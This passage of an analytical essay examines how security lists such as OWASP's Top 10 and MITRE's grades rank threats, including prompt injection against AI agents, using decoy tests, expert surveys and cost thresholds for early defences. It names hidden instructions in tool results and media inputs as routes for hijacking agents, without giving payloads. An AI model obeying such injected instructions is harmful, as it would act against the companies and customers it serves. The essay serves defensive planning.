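Researchers could test this by setting up 100 decoy assistants that appear to belong to ordinary small companies, each with an email address, invented customer records and no protection against injection. If each decoy had a 1 in 20 chance of being attacked within six months, the chance of at least one being attacked would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Six months without an attack would therefore be strong evidence that defenders are not holding back attacks on that scale. It would be weaker evidence about spies and others who choose their victims carefully, since they might never look at an unknown small company.

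As a simpler test, OWASP could ask practitioners at the next vote how many injection attempts their company saw in the past year, how many succeeded, and what the assistant was allowed to do. If the defence effect is real, companies that strictly limit the assistant should report many attempts and little harm, and companies that don't should report more harm for a similar number of attempts. If both groups report hardly any attempts, the explanation fails. The main difficulty is that companies with poor defences may also be poor at noticing attacks, so the researchers would have to examine some logs themselves.

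The spread of prompt injection to images, sound and video provides a third test. Invicti describes these routes as mostly undefended, so defenses can't explain a low count of attacks through them. If systems that accept these inputs become common over the next two years and incident records still contain almost no such attacks, OWASP will need another explanation. Attackers may be satisfied with plain text, but in that case the danger from images and sound was smaller than the 2026 list suggests.

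Even if all three tests came out in OWASP's favour, a company that already limits its assistants and sees few successful attacks would have a reason to keep its defences, but not necessarily to spend more on them. The security manager whose assistant can read 40,000 customer records with an administrator's login would have a reason to add defences, because the public count of incidents may be low only because of other companies' defences, which do not protect her.

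## Rules that combine foresight with evidence

For its 2026 list of threats to language model applications, OWASP gave practitioners' votes three times the weight of the incident data. Readers of the finished list can't easily tell which entries got their places because of the votes. OWASP's older Top 10, for web applications, uses a simpler rule. Eight entries are chosen from data, and practitioners choose the other two in a survey. Framework developers could also label each entry with the evidence behind it and let readers set their own priorities, demote a threat that nobody has seen used for a stated time, or ask experts for probabilities instead of votes.

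### Reserved places on the web list

OWASP adopted its rule after a dispute. In April 2017 the leaders of the web project published a draft with two new categories. SecurityWeek's *OWASP Proposes New Vulnerabilities for 2017 Top 10* lists them as "unprotected APIs" (the interfaces that programs use to exchange data) and "insufficient attack detection and prevention". Most of the anger was about the second, known as Insufficient Attack Protection or A7, which implied that every web application should detect, respond to and block attacks.

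The 2017 blog post *OWASP Top10 2017 draft released* alleged that Contrast Security had lobbied for A7 while selling a product that met it. Jeff Williams, one of the list's two original leaders, also co-founded Contrast. Contrast Security's *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10* acknowledged "very strong feelings" about his involvement and said that respected people were on both sides.

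Critics also argued that a missing defence isn't a vulnerability. Waratek, which sold the same kind of product, wanted OWASP to replace A7 with "a definable security risk based on quantifiable data", even though it admitted that it could benefit from A7. That makes its objection somewhat more credible. Williams told SD Times that the draft drew on 2.3 million vulnerabilities in 50,000 applications, but a count of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many attacks better protection would have stopped.

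In June 2017 OWASP rejected the draft and put a new team under Andrew van der Stock in charge, according to TechBeacon's *OWASP Top Ten update*. The team used a survey to choose up to two new entries, and added insecure deserialization and insufficient logging and monitoring. *2017 OWASP Top 10 Final Release is out, what's new?* (Paganini, 2017) reports that the final version, released in November 2017, used data from 23 contributors on more than 114,000 applications, and that OWASP published the data.

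Insufficient logging is also a missing defence, so Waratek's objection applies to it almost as well as to A7. But the procedure had changed. Practitioners had voted for logging in an open survey, and no single company was the obvious beneficiary. The new rule made the choice easier to trust, but it didn't settle what counts as a threat.

Under the current rule, described in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the project ranked 12 categories using test results from over 2.8 million applications, then promoted two based on the survey. It used the survey because researchers may need years to turn a newly discovered weakness into a test they can run on many applications, and some weaknesses may never be testable that way. The test data therefore describe the past, and the survey is meant to fill in what they miss.

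Those data give the share of tested applications in which testers found a weakness at least once, which averaged 3.73% for broken access control, the top category. OWASP adds scores for how easily attackers could exploit each kind of weakness and how much damage they could do. Even the eight data-based places therefore depend on how common and how serious a weakness is, not on observed exploitation. Companies that sell testing tools, including Contrast Security, supply much of the data, and their tools find only what they were built to find, so commercial interests can affect those eight places too.

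### How the survey's choices turned out

The survey has put four categories on the list since 2017:

| Category | First chosen by survey | What OWASP did later |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure deserialization | 2017 | Merged it into software and data integrity failures in 2021 |
| Insufficient logging and monitoring | 2017 | Kept it in 2021 and 2025, each time because of the survey |
| Server-side request forgery | 2021 | Merged it into broken access control in 2025 |
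| Software supply chain failures | 2025 | No later edition yet |

Deserialization is the step in which a program rebuilds an object from stored or transmitted data. If the program accepts data from an attacker, the attacker may be able to make it run their code. Attackers have done this since 2017, for example in the July 2025 break-ins to Microsoft SharePoint servers that companies ran themselves. But the 2021 merger put deserialization in a category with other weaknesses, so we can't tell from the category's later rank whether the 2017 voters were right.

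Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, came first in the 2021 survey. OWASP's data showed few cases, although testers looked for it more than for most weaknesses. The voters still had good reason to choose it. An attacker had used it to steal the records of about 100 million Capital One customers and applicants in 2019, and others had used it against Microsoft Exchange servers early in 2021. The voters were using knowledge of real attacks, not foresight, to correct the test data. This category has also had no rank of its own since the 2025 merger, so it is easy to lose track of. Reflectiz's *OWASP Top Ten 2025* says that it went into a different category.

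Logging has never qualified through the data, and OWASP says it "will always be underrepresented" there. A tester who attacks an application from outside usually can't see whether anyone has recorded the attack. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that only the voters can ever remove the entry, whatever the test results show.

Supply chain failures, in which attackers tamper with the components or tools that developers use, are a broader version of a category that qualified through data in 2021. Invicti's *OWASP Top 10* lists them as one of the survey's two choices for 2025. They have the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. OWASP attributes the low count to the difficulty of testing. It explains the scarcity of prompt injection incidents in a similar way, but the explanation for supply chain failures is easier to check because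 better tests should find more cases. If they don't by the next edition or two, OWASP should drop that explanation.

The record therefore provides fairly good evidence on whether attackers use the weaknesses that voters pick, but poor evidence on whether voters can foresee anything. Attackers had already used three of the four weaknesses, and the fourth, missing logs, helps them go unnoticed. OWASP could learn more from the next survey if it still counted each chosen weakness separately after merging it with others.

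Reserved places limit the damage from a bad vote or successful lobbying to two of the ten entries. They would also have made the 2026 AI list easier to interpret. Prompt injection would have dropped off a list based on incidents alone, but it could have taken one of the two reserved places, and readers would have known why it was there. However, the choice of two is arbitrary, and in a field as new as AI security, more than two serious threats may be missing from the data.

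OWASP covers misplaced trust in AI-generated code in an extra section, outside its ranked top 10. *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list* quotes Tanya Janca, one of the list's lead authors, on that decision. She says the team had no data to show that such code causes significantly more risk than human-written code, but thought it prudent to include the section because of community feedback and professional experience.

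### Labels and separate priorities

An evidence label does the same for every entry in a catalogue. The catalogue's author records how far an attack has got, as MITRE does with its three grades, without needing to know what systems each reader runs. Readers can then decide how urgent the attack is for their own systems without having to follow the research.

An organization can accept MITRE's grade for a threat and still set its own priority according to what its AI agent can do. For example, in July 2026 MITRE gave the low grade of Feasible to hidden instructions in the results that a tool returns to an AI agent. A bank might still put this threat near the top of its list if its agent can make payments after reading strangers' documents. A museum whose agent only looks up opening hours could ignore the threat even if MITRE raised the grade to Realized.

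The weakness of this rule is that readers must judge their own exposure. A bank has staff who can do this, while a small company may have bought the framework's advice because it has none. Such a company will probably use the grade as the priority, since the framework gives no other ordering. Authors could reduce this problem by adding a few worked examples for common systems, such as a public chatbot with no tools or an assistant that reads email.

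### Demotion after a long silence

Threats accumulate in a catalogue unless somebody removes old ones. An expiry rule sets a time, say three years, after which an entry is moved down or removed if nobody has seen the threat used. OWASP's web list offers a rough precedent, in which data led to an entry's removal although no fixed period had run out. OWASP added unvalidated redirects, a flaw that lets an attacker use a trusted site's link to send visitors somewhere else, in 2010. The 2017 draft dropped the entry, and GBHackers' *OWSAP TOP 10* gives its low prevalence as the reason.

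For AI attacks, the rule depends on whether anyone would have noticed and reported one. Suppose attackers use a method 12 times in three years, and each use has an independent 50% chance of reaching a public record. The chance of no reports is 0.5¹², or about 0.02%, so three years without a report would be strong evidence against use on that scale. If each use has only a 2% chance of reaching a record, the chance of no reports is 0.98¹², or 78%. With attacks continuing at the same rate, that chance would take about 37 years to fall to 5%.

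Present records are probably closer to the second case for many attacks on models. *Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) points out that most schemes for reporting AI incidents do not focus on security, and that legislation defines incidents by the harm done, not by how an attacker caused it. A three-year clock would therefore demote membership inference, which leaves few traces, even if attackers were using it.

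A lack of reported attacks could also mean that a defence is working. If a rule has made every bank check the instructions its AI agents receive, a regulator should look at similar companies without that defence before repealing the rule.

An expiry rule can work despite these problems if it applies only to attacks that would leave evidence, and if expiry triggers a review rather than deletion. The author could then lower the entry's rank but keep its name and description. The rule would suit optimised adversarial examples against public phishing detectors, since the companies that run the detectors can keep the pages and examine them. If someone later sold a tool that made such examples easy to produce, the author would restore the rank.

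### What a panel of experts can estimate

When there are few records, experts can still estimate how likely something is. The Delphi method is a structured way to collect these estimates. Experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Rank and reputation influence the answers less than they would in a meeting, and the process can reveal disagreements that arise only because experts read a question differently.

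Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. The experts did this once assuming no additional measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

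One of the 24 risks was attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, an area in which 103 of the experts claimed expertise. The panel did not judge it among the five most severe. Two of those five (AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and dangerous AI capabilities) concern what people or AI systems might do with AI's abilities, and only overlap with attacks on the systems themselves. With pragmatic measures in place, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more for every risk, but above 10% for only five, which did not include attacks on AI systems. Its estimate for those attacks was therefore between 5% and 10%.

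The experts' written reasons are more useful to a security team. One expert expected frequent incidents at the middle level, which covers losses of $1 million to $100 million. This expert thought measures such as signed software, strict isolation and practice drills would make the worst outcomes less likely, but mid-level incidents would stay common because more companies would be using AI. Another blamed prompt injection on an architecture that processes operator and user prompts identically, and expected outside filters to keep failing sometimes. One expert rejected the panel's view that model developers were primarily responsible, and held the companies that deploy the systems responsible instead.

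#### Estimates in place of incidents

Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The team found its results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a check loose enough that an estimate of 10% would pass if the platforms' estimate was 1%.

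A risk's rank can also depend on how experts are asked about it. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts picked their three main concerns, but twentieth when those with relevant expertise rated severity. In a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked whether the probabilities would change much if the question covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they wouldn't, the experts may have been attributing dangers to AI that would exist without it. The study has no comparison that could test this.

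A bigger problem for a list of attacks is that the question was about levels of harm, not the frequency of attacks, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* shows. The category also combines poisoned data, hijacked assistants, insecure hardware and flaws in developers' tools. An author therefore can't use the result to rank poisoning against prompt injection, and a security manager can't use it to work out her company's chance of being attacked. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns that the risk categories overlap and that their figures shouldn't be combined into one probability.

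The method could still produce usable forecasts if the questions were narrower. A panel could estimate the chance that at least three unrelated attackers will use a named attack on unwilling targets by a fixed date. After that date, the organisers can grade each expert with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. If the event didn't happen, a forecast of 70% would score 0.49 and a forecast of 20% would score 0.04. An expert who always said 50% would score 0.25. After a few dozen questions, the organisers could give more weight to experts who had done well. Until then, a panel's estimates are better-documented opinions, useful mainly where adequate records don't exist.

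### When early defence pays

A forecast becomes useful when a company compares it with the probability at which defending early is worth the money. Consider a company that is about to launch an AI agent and worries about hidden instructions in the results its tools return. It could build in a gateway, a program that checks each action the agent requests. All the figures here are illustrative and cover three years:

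- Building the gateway now costs $60,000 (c).
- Adding it later costs $90,000 (r), because programmers would have to rewrite the agent.
- A successful attack on the undefended agent costs $510,000 (L).
- The chance that an attacker tries this on the company within the three years is p.

If the company builds now, it pays c. If it waits and the attack comes without warning, it suffers the loss and then has to add the gateway anyway, so the expected cost of waiting is p(r + L). Early defence is cheaper when

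c < p(r + L), or p > c / (r + L)

With these figures the threshold is 60,000 / 600,000, or 10%.

Companies often get some warning, because they read about attacks on others. Let s be the chance that the attack arrives before the company has finished its late defence. The threshold becomes

p > c / (r + sL)

A defence that takes a year to add has a high s, and one that takes a week has a low s. Shared controls reduce the top of the fraction. If $45,000 of the gateway's cost covers access checks and logs that the company needs anyway, only $15,000 depends on this attack.

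| Situation | Calculation (in thousands of dollars) | Early defence pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Late defence never ready in time | 60 / (90 + 510) | 10% |
| Late defence ready in time half the time | 60 / (90 + 255) | 17% |
| Late defence always ready in time | 60 / 90 | 67% |
| Never ready in time, with shared controls | 15 / (90 + 510) | 2.5% |
| Always ready in time, with shared controls | 15 / 90 | 17% |

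Suppose a sceptic puts p at 4% and a believer puts it at 30%. Both should build the gateway now if it consists mostly of shared controls and one started late would not be ready in time, but both should wait if it has no shared controls and they could add it within the warning period. Their disagreement about attackers affects the decision only when the threshold lies between their estimates, as it does in the first row. For many defences, the manager could therefore decide by finding out how long the work takes and what else it is useful for, without settling the value of p.

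The 10% threshold applies only if a gateway built now would stop the eventual attack. If the gateway has only an even chance of stopping it, and the company otherwise pays for the loss and the late defence as well, the threshold doubles to 20%. False alarms lower the threshold, because a company that waits may pay the higher price for a late defence after reading about attacks that would never have reached it.

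### Different thresholds for naming, ranking and requiring

The same comparison applies to the author of a framework, but the costs depend on what the author does with a threat.

For naming, suppose that reading the entry takes $150 of an engineer's time. Suppose also that knowing about the attack would help someone recognise it sooner, reducing the $600,000 cost of an undefended attack by 5%, or $30,000. Naming is then worthwhile if p is above 150 / 30,000, or 0.5%.

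If the company ranks the threat first, it will build the gateway and may postpone other work. If delaying its access controls adds $30,000 in expected losses, the total cost of early defence rises to $90,000. With no warning of the attack, the threshold then rises from 10% to 15%.

Suppose a legal requirement covers 100 companies, and each spends $60,000 on the gateway and $10,000 on paperwork, for a total of $7 million. Only 40 of them have agents an attacker could reach, so the expected saving is 40 × $600,000 × p, or $24 million × p. The requirement pays for itself if p is above 29%.

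These thresholds don't always rise in that order, because the requirement may prevent losses to customers that the companies don't have to pay for. If a successful attack costs customers another $600,000, the saving doubles and the threshold falls to about 15%, the same as for ranking. The Delphi panel's answers suggest this concern is realistic, since the experts judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks but gave most of the responsibility to developers and governments. A legislature can therefore have good reason to require a defence that no company would buy for itself. However, a requirement that is too broad can raise the threshold for everyone. Limiting the law to agents that read outsiders' material would spare the other 60 companies.

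### When readers treat every entry as a duty

This assumes that readers can distinguish naming a threat from requiring action on it. Critics of early listing reply that many won't, and they have some evidence. OWASP calls its web list a "standard awareness document", as quoted in Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained*. But Reflectiz says that people often use the list as a baseline for compliance checks and audits, and that it influences procurement and the questionnaires customers send to suppliers. In 2017, TechBeacon's *OWASP's Top Ten update* predicted that the disputed A7 entry would affect many security products, because their makers classify vulnerabilities by the list's categories.

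Caveats also get lost as people repeat a finding. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened its account of the Delphi study with a "one-in-five chance" that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm on a scale that might kill millions of people. The article attributed this estimate to the experts. Further down, it gave the fuller definition of catastrophe, which also includes a $100 billion loss with no deaths, but it left out the warning that the percentages measure belief.

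The objection is right about short lists. If auditors turn every entry into a duty, the cost of naming a threat rises from $150 of reading time to the cost of the requirement, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 29%. Authors who know that auditors use their list should therefore apply the threshold for a requirement to every entry and publish early warnings elsewhere. OWASP's separate section on AI-generated code is a good model.

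The case against long catalogues is weaker, because a company would struggle to tick off 178 entries, and a label can stay with an entry when it is copied if the label is a field in the data rather than a sentence in an introduction. PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference*, an unofficial site built from public datasets, shows "evidence level: feasible" beside individual attack techniques. Readers therefore see the label, though that doesn't prove they act on it.

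Customers and regulators could also include this distinction in their requirements. A contract might require a working defence against every relevant attack graded Realized, but only a short written assessment, with a date for the next review, for the others. This would give companies a reason to dispute grades with MITRE. Because of this, and because some grades are already doubtful, the contract should let either side challenge a grade. Under such a contract, the security manager could write the assessment for a Feasible attack in an afternoon while her one engineer kept fixing the access controls.
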